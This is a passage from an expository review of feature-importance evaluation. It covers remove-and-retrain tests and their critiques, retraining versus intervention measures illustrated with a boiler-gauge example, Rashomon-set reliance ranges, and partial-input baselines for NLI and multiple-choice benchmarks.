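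Hooker and colleagues then tested three popular methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Plain gradients score a pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the output, and the other two methods refine this approach. All three did worse than random scores on all three image collections and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's scores over 15 noisy copies of an image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, both did far better than random.

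They acknowledged the main weakness, which is that the network they tested was not the one the scores explained. They argued that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were of no use to that network or other pixels carry the same information. To detect the second case, they measured accuracy at several levels of removal, expecting a sudden drop once the last redundant pixel was removed.

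In the boiler example, a correct explanation of the controller credits only gauge 1. Deleting gauge 1 and retraining leaves accuracy unchanged, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with procedures that deliberately select a few cues and drop the rest. They advised blanking out the ignored cues before retraining so that the new model could not pick them up. But that requires knowing which cues the model ignores, which for a neural network is usually what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

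Their check on artificial data has a related problem. They made 16 cues, only four of which contained the signal, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the other 12 first, the fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until they started removing the four informative cues. They took this as proof that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 cues also shared a source of noise. A linear model fitted to all of them will generally put weight on the 12, because they help it estimate the noise and subtract it from the four. The fixed model probably did rely on the 12 cues, and if so, its fall in accuracy correctly reflected how it worked. The retrained models showed that the data contain enough information to make equally accurate predictions without those cues.

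ROAR remains in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it one of the more defensible tests of whether an explanation is faithful, because it controls for off-distribution inputs, but adds that the computation required has kept its use to a small scale. Hooker and colleagues' own study required 540 altered image collections, with five networks trained on each. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies a version that needs less computation to tabular data on incomes and credit card defaults. It averages the scores over all training cases into one ranking and replaces the top columns with their means. Every case then loses the same columns, so the test is effectively a series of ordinary retraining tests on groups of cues. It can show whether the ranking found cues that the training procedure cannot replace, but it cannot be used to evaluate the explanation of one person's score. *Unifying VXAI* (2025),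 a review of methods for evaluating explanations, likewise notes that retraining does not directly assess the original explanation for a specific case.

### Leftover information

Cai and colleagues tried to explain why respected methods did worse than chance. In their view, ROAR gives an explanation a better score for finding every cue relevant to the task, but an explanation is meant to find the cues the model uses. Any relevant cues the model didn't use stay in the images, and the retrained network learns from them. They call these remaining cues residual information.

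They blame the sign of the scores in particular. In many methods, a negative score marks a pixel as evidence against the chosen label. Suppose stripes are strong evidence for "tiger" and weaker evidence for "tabby cat". In a picture of a tabby, the stripes push the network towards "tiger", so they get a negative score. Removing the highest-scoring pixels therefore deletes the stripes from the tiger pictures but leaves them in the tabby pictures. A retrained network can then treat stripes as a sure sign of a tabby. Cai and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, removal makes such shared features more informative about the label.

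The obvious fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In an example with 90% of pixels removed, Cai and colleagues found that this brought accuracy with Integrated Gradients to 6% below the level for random removal, so the method now did better than chance. Hooker and colleagues' results support the diagnosis. When they squared the scores of their three basic methods, which also removes the sign, all three went from worse than random to slightly better. But the improvement was small, so the sign doesn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

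Ignoring the sign does nothing about redundant cues. Cai and colleagues therefore propose reversing the test by keeping the top-scoring pixels, removing the rest and retraining. A good explanation should then lead to high accuracy. In their experiments on three small image collections, Integrated Gradients came first every time, as they had expected from its theory. This result is weaker evidence for the benchmark than it looks, because it shows only that the benchmark favours the method its designers already thought best. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found that all the methods scored about the same.

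Keeping and retraining also fails in the boiler example. An explanation that wrongly gave gauge 2 all the credit would get the top score, because a controller trained on gauge 2 alone works perfectly.

Another proposal, from Cai and colleagues, handles this better. The tester starts from the explained network, freezes every layer except the last, and adjusts that layer on the altered images. The last layer receives only what the frozen layers already extract, so it can't start using a cue they don't pick up. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this method is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The adjusted network still differs from the deployed one, but the two share most of their weights.

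On ImageNet, this version gave sensible results for ResNet-50, but for SwinT, a network with a different design, Integrated Gradients did no better than random scores. Cai and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, both related to how the method works. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, and opposing effects along that path can cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it gives both inputs a score of zero although both affect the output. If they are right, the test detected a real fault in the explanation, but they did not establish which reason, if either, applies to SwinT.

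### Better scores from less information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) raise a more basic objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They prove that an explanation can get a better ROAR score while its information about the model is destroyed.

Their example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which are independent coin flips with values 0 or 1, and the correct answer is X₁. A variable Z, equally likely to be 1 or 2, indicates which input the model and the explanation method treat as important. The explanation gives that input a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, so anyone who sees the scores knows Z. Removing the top-scoring input deletes X₁ only half the time and X₂ otherwise, so the best retrained model would still be right 75% of the time.

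Now suppose we process the scores without looking at the model or the data, replacing the first score with the sum of the two, which is always 3, and the second with a number slightly below 3. The new scores are the same whatever Z is, so they contain no information about the model. But they always rank X₁ first, so removal always deletes X₁. The retrained model can then only guess, and its accuracy falls to 50%, so the explanation has improved by ROAR's standard.

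The trick depends on luck, since putting X₂ on top would have produced the worst possible score. The proof shows that a better score doesn't guarantee a better explanation, but not how often the score improves when the explanation doesn't. To find out, Song and colleagues used real images and processed the pixel scores in two simple ways. Max-pooling replaces each pixel's score with the highest score nearby, and Gaussian filtering blurs the scores. Neither uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about how the network decides.

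They made 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine sets of scores and three levels of removal, averaging each result over five runs. Max-pooling lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 74 comparisons, and blurring did so in 76. Some of these changes were small, but the counts include them regardless of size. Results were similar with ROAD, a variant designed to stop the retrained network from inferring the label from the shape of the deleted region. Max-pooling improved the ROAD score in 76 comparisons and blurring in 78.

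The likely cause is the shape of the holes. Song and colleagues compared two ways of deleting pixels from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, both of them random and ignorant of the network. One deleted scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area. The retrained networks reached these accuracies:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
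| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered holes leave most of the bird recognisable, while a large rectangle can cover it completely. Under ROAR, the random rectangle would count as a far better explanation than the random pixels. Smoother scores also went with lower accuracy across the explanation methods. A straight line fitted to the results accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation, depending on the collection and how much was removed.

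This casts doubt on SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the methods that did well in the original study. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting how smooth each method's scores are alongside the accuracy. Their experiments cover only images, and the bias may take a different form in text or tables, where neighbouring inputs need not resemble each other.

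### Is retraining the wrong question for an audit?

Aghilar and colleagues reject retraining for auditing a deployed model, arguing that it shows only what a new model could learn. They keep the model fixed and replace the inputs they leave out with values from a reference set. By comparing the loss across many combinations of inputs, they divide each input's contribution into a unique part, a redundant part that other inputs can supply, and a part that appears only in combination with others.

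They are plainly right about the boiler. For the controller that copies gauge 1, their method would count gauge 1's whole contribution as unique and assign none to gauge 2, whereas a retraining test would show that the gauges are completely redundant. An outside auditor often can't retrain the model anyway, because that requires the developer's data and training procedure, and an auditor who trains an imitation instead learns about the imitation rather than the original model.

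But a retraining test can sometimes show that the deployed model uses a cue. If no controller without gauges can get its loss below 2.67, and the installed one has a loss of 0, then the installed one must be using at least one gauge. More generally, a model that beats every possible model without the cue must be using the cue. The tester needs good reason to think that the retrained models came close to the best possible, since a poor training run would also produce a gap. If a model retrained without the cue does as well as the deployed model, the deployed model may or may not use the cue.

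Aghilar and colleagues' alternative also requires choosing a reference set, which retraining avoids. They acknowledge that this set defines what their method measures and do not claim that any one set is correct. In their tests on small artificial problems, changing the set altered the typical result by less than 10%. On real images, the filled-in regions may again be unlike anything the model has seen.

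In their chest X-ray experiment, they graded explanations of a fixed classifier on 880 images by deleting regions and measuring how fast its output fell, without retraining. Lower scores were better. Their method scored 0.269, and a random map scored 0.309, which was better than two established methods, plain gradients (0.315) and Grad-CAM (0.332). We can't tell from the scores alone whether those two methods are worse than chance at finding what this classifier uses, or whether the deletions disturb the classifier in ways unrelated to the information they remove.

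## When the two tests agree and when they disagree

In the example so far, the boiler's two gauges have always shown the same pressure. Real gauges each have their own error, and if we add a little of it to the example, we can compare the two tests in exact numbers.

### Two noisy gauges

Suppose the correct valve setting equals the pressure, which has a variance of 1. Each gauge shows the pressure plus an independent error with a variance of 0.1. The pressure and both errors follow bell curves, and a reading of 0 means average pressure. The deployed controller copies gauge 1, so its average squared error is 0.1, the variance of that gauge's error.

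Scrambling gauge 1 feeds the controller a reading from an unrelated moment. These readings have a variance of 1.1, and the correct settings have a variance of 1. Because the two are now unrelated, their variances add up to a squared error of 2.1. Dividing this by the error before scrambling gives the controller's reliance on gauge 1, which is 2.1 / 0.1 = 21. Scrambling gauge 2 doesn't change the controller's output, so its reliance on gauge 2 is 1.

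Now suppose the training procedure can produce only controllers that copy one gauge. If the engineers delete gauge 1 from the log and train again, the new controller copies gauge 2. Its squared error is again 0.1, so algorithm reliance on gauge 1 is 0.

The best possible predictor does something that neither controller can do. It combines the gauges, whose errors partly cancel, and shrinks the result slightly towards the average pressure:

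prediction = (10/21) × (gauge 1 + gauge 2)

The best prediction from both gauges has a squared error of 1/21, about 0.048. With only one gauge, the best prediction is 10/11 of the reading, and the error is 1/11, about 0.091. Adding either gauge to the other therefore lowers the best achievable error by 1/11 − 1/21 = 10/231, about 0.043.

| | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed controller's reliance on the gauge | 21 | 1 |
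| Rise in error when engineers retrain a copying controller without it | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in the lowest possible error without it | 0.043 | 0.043 |

Gauge 2 thus has predictive value that the controller does not use and the retraining test does not detect. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the error in an importance score into estimation error, which comes from scoring the fitted models on a limited sample, and model error, which is the difference between a cue's importance in the population and its importance to the fitted models. The retraining test's error here, the whole difference between 0 and 0.043, is model error. More test cases would not reduce it, because this training procedure cannot combine two gauges no matter how much data it has.

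### Why a rise is evidence and no rise is not

As noted above, a model that beats every possible model without a cue must be using the cue. Under ideal conditions, the same holds for training loss within a limited set of models. Let F be the set of models the training procedure can choose from, and let F₋ be the models in F that ignore the cue, meaning that changing the cue never changes their output. Assume that training on everything finds the lowest training loss in F and that training without the cue finds the lowest in F₋.

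Every model in F₋ is also in F, so the smaller set cannot contain a better model than the larger one:

min loss in F₋ ≥ min loss in F

Now suppose that the trained model f has the lowest loss in F and ignores the cue. Then f is itself in F₋, and the lowest loss there can be no higher than f's own:

min loss in F₋ ≤ loss(f) = min loss in F

Both statements can hold only if the two minimum losses are equal, so removing a cue that the trained model ignores cannot raise the minimum. Therefore, if removing a cue raises the minimum, the trained model uses that cue.

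If the minimum stays the same, we can't conclude anything from that, as the example of the two copying controllers shows. If the training procedure could instead produce any weighted sum of the two readings, removing gauge 1 would raise the minimum from 1/21 to 1/11, and the best weighted sum uses gauge 1.

Real retraining tests don't meet these ideal conditions, partly because training a large neural network rarely finds the lowest possible loss. Even if the deployed model ignores the cue, the test can show a rise in loss of up to δ when the retraining run stops δ above the minimum. A rise is evidence that the model uses the cue only when it exceeds δ, and for a neural network the tester usually doesn't know δ.

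Random seeds are a problem when the tester compares the retrained model with a fresh model trained on everything, rather than with the deployed model. If training were exact, this would not matter, because a rise in the minimum means that every model that reaches the minimum uses the cue. But inexact runs with different seeds can produce models that use different cues, so a rise may show that the fresh model uses the cue without showing whether the deployed model does.

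The proof also concerns training loss, while testers normally measure loss on new cases. Suppose the log includes two gauges that have no errors and a timer that happened to match the pressure exactly during the logged weeks. The deployed controller copies gauge 2. The engineers delete gauge 1 and retrain, and the new controller happens to copy the timer. Its training loss is still zero, but it fails the following month. Loss on new cases has therefore risen after the engineers deleted a gauge that the deployed controller never read.

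*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) describes a related effect in overparameterised models, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit the training data. Training tends to produce a model with small weights, so the model tends to use a spurious feature that lets it fit the data with smaller ones. Removing the feature changes which of the many well-fitting models training selects, and the new one can be less accurate. A rise in test loss may therefore come from this change in selection rather than from the loss of information that the task required.

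Finally, the deployed model may come from a different process than the models an auditor trains to test it. Suppose an engineer built the copying controller as a quick solution, and the auditor trains weighted sums. When the auditor removes gauge 2, the error of the best weighted sum rises from 0.048 to 0.091, even though the deployed controller ignores gauge 2.

The auditor can avoid this mistake by using the deployed controller's own error, 0.1, as the benchmark. The best weighted sum without gauge 2 has a lower error, 0.091, so the test provides no evidence that the controller uses gauge 2. The proof holds with this benchmark even if the deployed model is far from the best in F. It requires only that F contain the deployed model, that the auditor measure both losses on the same data, and that the search without the cue be exact.

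### Conditions for agreement

Raskutti and colleagues work out when different notions of irrelevance coincide. Three of their notions correspond to the three objects in this comparison. A cue is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, which is what an intervention test checks. It is irrelevant in terms of risk if removing it does not raise the lowest loss that a class of models can achieve, which is what an ideal retraining test measures. It is conditionally irrelevant if it gives no further information about the outcome once the other cues are known, which depends only on the data.

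Functional and conditional irrelevance provably coincide if the cues determine the outcome exactly, no cue is redundant, and some technical conditions hold on smoothness and the range of values that occur. Conditional irrelevance and irrelevance in terms of risk coincide if the class of models contains the true relationship and the loss scores the whole predicted distribution of outcomes instead of a single best guess.

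The function in the first result is the true relationship between the cues and the outcome. The result therefore applies to a deployed model only if the model has learned that relationship, and many accurate models have not.

Each condition can fail separately. Redundancy causes the failure in the earlier example of a function that averages two identical inputs. When both inputs are 0, the function returns 0, and changing one of them to 2 raises the output to 1, even though either input could be removed without losing information.

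Raskutti and colleagues also simulated a noisy version with 18 cues. Six of them formed three pairs of near-copies, the outcome depended on the average of each pair, and the other twelve were noise. Retraining without one cue at a time gave little importance to any of the six. Estimation errors gave the noise cues similar scores, so the scores didn't distinguish the six from the noise. Scrambling the cues in the true function gave the near-copies high importance.

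The tests disagree in the opposite way when the class of models is too limited. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the outcome equals the square of an input, the plain input is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If a procedure can fit only straight lines, removing the squared input raises the lowest squared error from 0 to 4/45, about 0.089, although no information is lost. The best remaining line is flat because the outcome is equally high on both sides of zero.

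For an outcome that the cues do not fully determine, Raskutti and colleagues use pairs in which one cue sets the average outcome and the other sets how widely outcomes scatter around it. A function that predicts the average ignores the second cue, and removing that cue does not raise the lowest achievable squared error. By both the intervention and retraining tests, the second cue is irrelevant, yet it indicates how far off a prediction is likely to be. In a boiler, such a cue might come from a vibration sensor that indicates how unsteady the pressure is but not how high. A loss that scores the whole predicted distribution would reflect the cue's value.

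*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* shows that functional and conditional irrelevance also coincide for noisy outcomes, as long as the outcome is a function of the cues plus noise that is independent of the cues. The noisy gauges meet this condition. The best predictor uses both gauges, and removing either one raises the lowest possible error.

The paper also proves that, for the best predictor under squared error, replacing a cue with a random value consistent with the other cues raises the error by exactly twice as much as removing the cue and retraining. For either noisy gauge, the error rises by 20/231 with replacement and by 10/231 with removal and retraining. This relation does not hold for the deployed controller. Replacing its gauge 1 reading with one consistent with gauge 2 raises its squared error from 0.1 to 0.28, while retraining a copying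 controller without gauge 1 does not raise the error.

The paper uses this relation to dispute a common view that retraining scores and scrambling scores are not comparable because retraining shifts attention from one model to the learning procedure. It quotes the researcher Christoph Molnar for this view. The paper argues that both scores are usually meant to estimate the same property of the population, and that the model is only a stand-in for the process behind the data. This is reasonable for a scientist whose model is close to the best predictor. The common view is safer for someone auditing a particular model, and the paper itself grants that retraining makes the scores depend on the training procedure.

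Perfect accuracy does not guarantee agreement either. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of data that record height in both centimetres and inches, where a model may learn from only one column. The paper proves that scores with the standard properties of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, cannot always be the same for the data and for a model that predicts perfectly. The only exception is the degenerate case where every cue's score for the data is zero.

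### The range of reliance among good models

When several models predict about equally well, a tester can ask how much any of them relies on a cue. Fisher and colleagues define a Rashomon set as all the models in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε above that of a reference model:

R(ε) = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε }

The Rashomon set is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set. For the two copying controllers, the range for gauge 1 is 1 to 21.

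If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class depends much on the cue, and developers can drop it with little loss of accuracy whichever model they build next. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on it. The range covers any deployed model that belongs to the class and predicts well enough, however that model was chosen. Fisher and colleagues could therefore apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores the risk of reoffending, by assuming that their class contained a good model that relied on the cue as much as COMPAS did.

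The range of reliance also connects the two tests. Here the controllers are all weighted sums of the noisy gauges, with the best one as the reference. If the tester accepts errors up to 0.06, reliance on gauge 1 runs from about 3 to about 20, so every acceptable controller uses gauge 1. If the tester accepts errors up to 0.1, the range runs from just under 1 to about 21, and some acceptable controllers ignore the gauge altogether. Such controllers become acceptable once the limit reaches 1/11, or about 0.091, which is the lowest error that any controller can reach without gauge 1. In general, the set of acceptable models includes one that ignores the cue exactly when the tolerance ε is at least the rise in error that an ideal retraining test would find. The retraining test measures how much the error rises without the cue, and the range shows how much reliance on the cue can vary among models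 within a given tolerance.

Separate ranges for each cue can mislead in the same way as deleting one cue at a time. Among the copying controllers, the range for each gauge starts at 1, but no controller ignores both. A scatter plot shows this if each dot is a model and each axis measures reliance on one gauge. *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising Rashomon sets, describes earlier work that used such plots.

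The range also depends on which models the tester admits. An error of 0.1 is the best available if only copying controllers count. If weighted sums count too, that error is about twice the best, and a strict tolerance excludes the same controllers. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) reports a comparable case in a standard test task that a neural network seems able to solve perfectly. TreeFARMS finds only near-optimal decision trees, so its set leaves that solution out.

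Sampling adds another uncertainty. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, made 500 new versions of a data set of 124 cases by drawing cases at random with replacement. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than ten thousand across these versions. The models' reliance on one cue, where 0 means no reliance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one version and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher with the first version would conclude that good models can do without the cue, while a researcher with the second would conclude that all good models need it.

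To fix this, they replace the range with a distribution. For each resampled data set, they find the Rashomon set and record what share of its models have a reliance below each possible value. They then average these shares over all the resamples. Models that do well on many resamples therefore count for more than models that do well on only a few.

All of this is much harder for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues call computing model class reliance an open problem for any class of models where finding the lowest training loss is itself an open problem, which includes neural networks. Researchers can now list the complete Rashomon set for decision trees and for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each cue. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) notes that methods also exist for risk scores and for prototypical-part networks, which classify an image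 by comparing its parts with learned examples. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the method for prototypical-part networks as the first approximation of a Rashomon set for computer vision, and it covers only that kind of network.

For other networks, researchers collect a sample of good models. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) lists three ways to do so: training repeatedly, adjusting the weights of a finished model, and switching off random units while the model is in use, which is called dropout. Dropout takes much less computation than the other two.

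Repeated training can produce fairly large samples of models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 50 medical-imaging models for each combination of data set and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) built separate pools of models, varying one factor in each: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the dropout during training.

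A sample of models can prove that the range is wide but not that it is narrow. Finding one good model that ignores the cue shows that the bottom of the range is no higher than 1. But if all 50 models in a sample depend on the cue, a 51st that ignores it may still exist, perhaps one that ordinary training would seldom find. So for large networks, researchers usually can't show that every good model needs a cue, which is the more useful half of model class reliance.

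### Reading the two results together

A tester who runs both tests on the same cue can get four combinations of results. Under ideal conditions, the proof above rules out the combination in which the loss rises after retraining even though the deployed model ignores the cue. If that combination appears, the tester should look for a cause before drawing any conclusion. The retraining run may not have reached the lowest loss it could, the deployed model may come from a different process, the loss may rise only on new cases, or the intervention may have been too weak or tried on too few cases to reveal that the model depends on the cue. The table gives the conclusion each combination supports, with an example from the noisy gauges.

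| | Loss rises after retraining without the cue | Loss does not rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes when the tester changes the cue** | The deployed model uses the cue, and this training procedure cannot fully replace it. A richer procedure might. *Example: gauge 1, if the deployed controller is the best weighted sum.* | The deployed model uses the cue, but a new model could do as well without it. Removing the cue from the running model may still cause a failure. *Example: gauge 1, if both the deployed and the retrained controllers copy one gauge.* |
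| **Output does not change** | The cue probably has predictive value that the deployed model does not use, unless a fault in either test explains the result. *Example: gauge 2, if the deployed controller copies gauge 1 and the auditor retrains weighted sums.* | Neither test gives evidence that the deployed model uses the cue or that the procedure needs it. The cue may still be informative, or become essential if another cue is lost. *Example: gauge 2, if both the deployed and the retrained controllers copy one gauge.* |

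## Testing whether a model relies on a spurious cue

A spurious cue predicts the correct answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. One example is the timer that happened to match the boiler's pressure for a few weeks. A model that depends on such a cue can do well on test cases from the same source and then fail in use. The data and the task determine whether a cue is spurious, but a particular model may or may not rely on it. Language researchers have often treated evidence about the data as evidence about the model.

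### Models that never saw the premise

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The workers fell into habits, such as often using the words "no", "sleeping" and "cat" in contradictions, so the wording of a hypothesis partly revealed its label.

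In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested how well models could predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. They trained models this way on ten datasets. On SNLI, the model was right 69.0% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, the model scored 55.5%, compared with 35.5% for the most common label. The hypothesis-only model did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, and on one of them it also beat the best published result for models that read both sentences.

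A model trained on only part of each input is a partial-input baseline, and building one is a retraining test. Poliak and colleagues concluded that irregularities in the dataset's hypotheses might let a model score well without considering the premise, and they recommended that researchers report this baseline alongside their results. Many readers went further and took the baseline as proof that models trained on both sentences ignored the premise. That doesn't follow, just as the success of a boiler controller trained on gauge 2 alone doesn't show that the installed controller reads gauge 2.

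In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare training a model on data with spurious cues to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A student who sees only half of each example has to cheat, but one who sees the whole example may still learn the task properly.

The language model RoBERTa was trained on SNLI twice, once on the hypotheses alone and once on the premises and hypotheses together. The first version reached an accuracy of 0.70 and the second 0.91. If 0.70 is close to the best accuracy possible from the hypotheses alone, this gap shows that the second version uses the premise. But it might use the premise only for the hard cases and ignore it whenever the hypothesis reveals the answer.

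Srikanth and Rudinger therefore picked the examples where ignoring the premise would be easiest, which were those that either the partial-input model or a simple model based on word counts had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks an ox in a green field, and in the new one the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. One author wrote the edits, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. Of the 600 edited examples, half came from SNLI and half from a related task, in which the model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

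A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get nearly all of these examples wrong. The word-count model, which received both sentences, scored only 16% on the SNLI half. RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, but 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment. It scored 75% and 76% on the two kinds in the related task.

That exception matters because the paper describes accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%. The 0.42 comes from only 50 examples, but a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 would very rarely score that low on 50. RoBERTa may have kept answering "neutral" because the hypothesis sounded neutral, or it may have read the new premise and misjudged it. The first seems more likely, because the same model scored 0.90 when a contradiction became an entailment. It therefore had no general trouble recognising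 entailment, though the comparison isn't exact because the edited sentences differed.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that such models ignore the premise, but it only partly supports the second half of the paper's title, because this model usually used the premise but often failed to in one kind of case. The paper's discussion is more careful. It says that models overcome these cues in many but not all cases, and that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a full model *might* be ignoring something.

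### Swapping in a premise from another example

Writing edits by hand limits such a test to a few hundred cases. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates the edits. Its counterfactual attentiveness test replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. Two unrelated sentences should get the label "neutral", so the test uses only cases where the model first predicted something else. It tries five replacement premises for each case and counts how often the prediction changes. A score of 100% means that the prediction changed after every replacement. Deleting the premise would be simpler but would give the model an out-of-distribution input.

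The test works only if random pairs are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each collection by hand, and the assumption held for 92% to 100% of them in the ten collections they kept. They left out SNLI, the collection that had started the dispute, because the assumption held for only 70% of its pairs. SNLI's captions repeatedly mention the same sorts of people, and readers assume that "a man" and "the person" are the same individual.

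They ran the test on twelve language models fine-tuned on each text collection. The table shows the results for six collections and the best partial-input baseline for each.

| Collection | Best accuracy from part of the input | Accuracy of the commonest label | Predictions that changed after the swap, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 61.7% | 35.4% | 46.9–81.8% |
| RTE (inference) | 63.2% | 52.7% | 97.0–100% |
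| WANLI (inference) | 55.7% | 48.3% | 97.8–99.8% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 78.8% | 63.2% | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 58.6% | 55.8% | 78.7–100% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 98.5% | 33.4% | 97.6–99.5% |

On MNLI, many predictions stayed the same when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. The model that changed the smallest share of its predictions had barely learned the task, but even DeBERTa-large, which had the highest ordinary accuracy (91.3%), changed only 68.6%. On QQP, where one question of a pair also predicts the label fairly well by itself, nearly every prediction changed. So the same kinds of model can rely on a spurious cue in one dataset but hardly use a similar cue in another.

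SQuAD is a weaker contrast, though it looks like an even sharper one. Its "question only" baseline received the question together with an unrelated passage into which the researchers had inserted the answer. A model could find the answer because it didn't fit the passage, so the 98.5% does not mean that the questions alone contain the answers.

PAWS shows the opposite pattern. One sentence alone predicts almost nothing, but two versions of RoBERTa still kept about a fifth of their predictions after the swap. The two sentences in each PAWS pair use nearly the same words, so the models had probably never seen an unrelated pair in training. They may have kept those predictions because the inputs were unfamiliar, not because they relied on one sentence. The same doubt applies to some of the MNLI result.

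The test can also miss real reliance on a cue. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that predicts entailment whenever the two sentences share many words would get a near-perfect score, because randomly paired sentences share few words. The test also excludes every case that the model first labels neutral, which is where Srikanth and Rudinger found that the premise had too little effect.

GPT-3 learned the task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. With no examples, its accuracy on MNLI was 53.7%, and 92.9% of its predictions changed after the swap. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, and the share of predictions that changed fell to 62.0%. How much a language model relies on a cue can therefore depend on the prompt, so an auditor should test with the prompt that the deployed system will use. Although reliance fell as accuracy rose here, higher accuracy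 doesn't imply less reliance on a spurious cue.

### Answering without the question

For current language models, the best-known partial-input test removes the question from a multiple-choice exam and leaves only the choices. The tester tells the model that the question is missing and that it can use any strategy. As in an intervention test, the model's weights stay fixed, but the task is different from the normal one. Success shows that the model can work out answers from the choices alone, but doesn't show how it answers when it can also read the question.

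In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly college-level subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate-level subjects). All 12 did well above chance when they saw only the answer choices, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC this way. Letting the models reason before answering improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

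They then read 180 reasoning traces from three of the models to see how the models chose answers. Some traces used shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these tricks were associated with wrong answers. More often, the model recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it guessed the question but chose wrongly, the figures were 9% and 13%.

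These findings depend on whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks, including whether the traces mentioned cues planted in the choices, and they treat the traces as "soft evidence". They also cannot rule out that the models had seen some questions in training.

Editing the options gives more direct evidence about a single item. One question asked which of four things could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer picked the correct option. So on this item, the model had been relying on which option was the odd one out.

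*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction between tricks and inference to 12 benchmarks. Its software counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the choices alone and the question they guess from those choices doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items without the question, but the software found shortcuts in only 6%. Removing the items with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

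This is good evidence that choices-only accuracy overstates the number of faulty items, but the 6% may be too low. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, and a model that has memorised an item can reconstruct its question without inferring it. The judge that compares the guessed question with the real one also agrees with human annotators only about 82% of the time.

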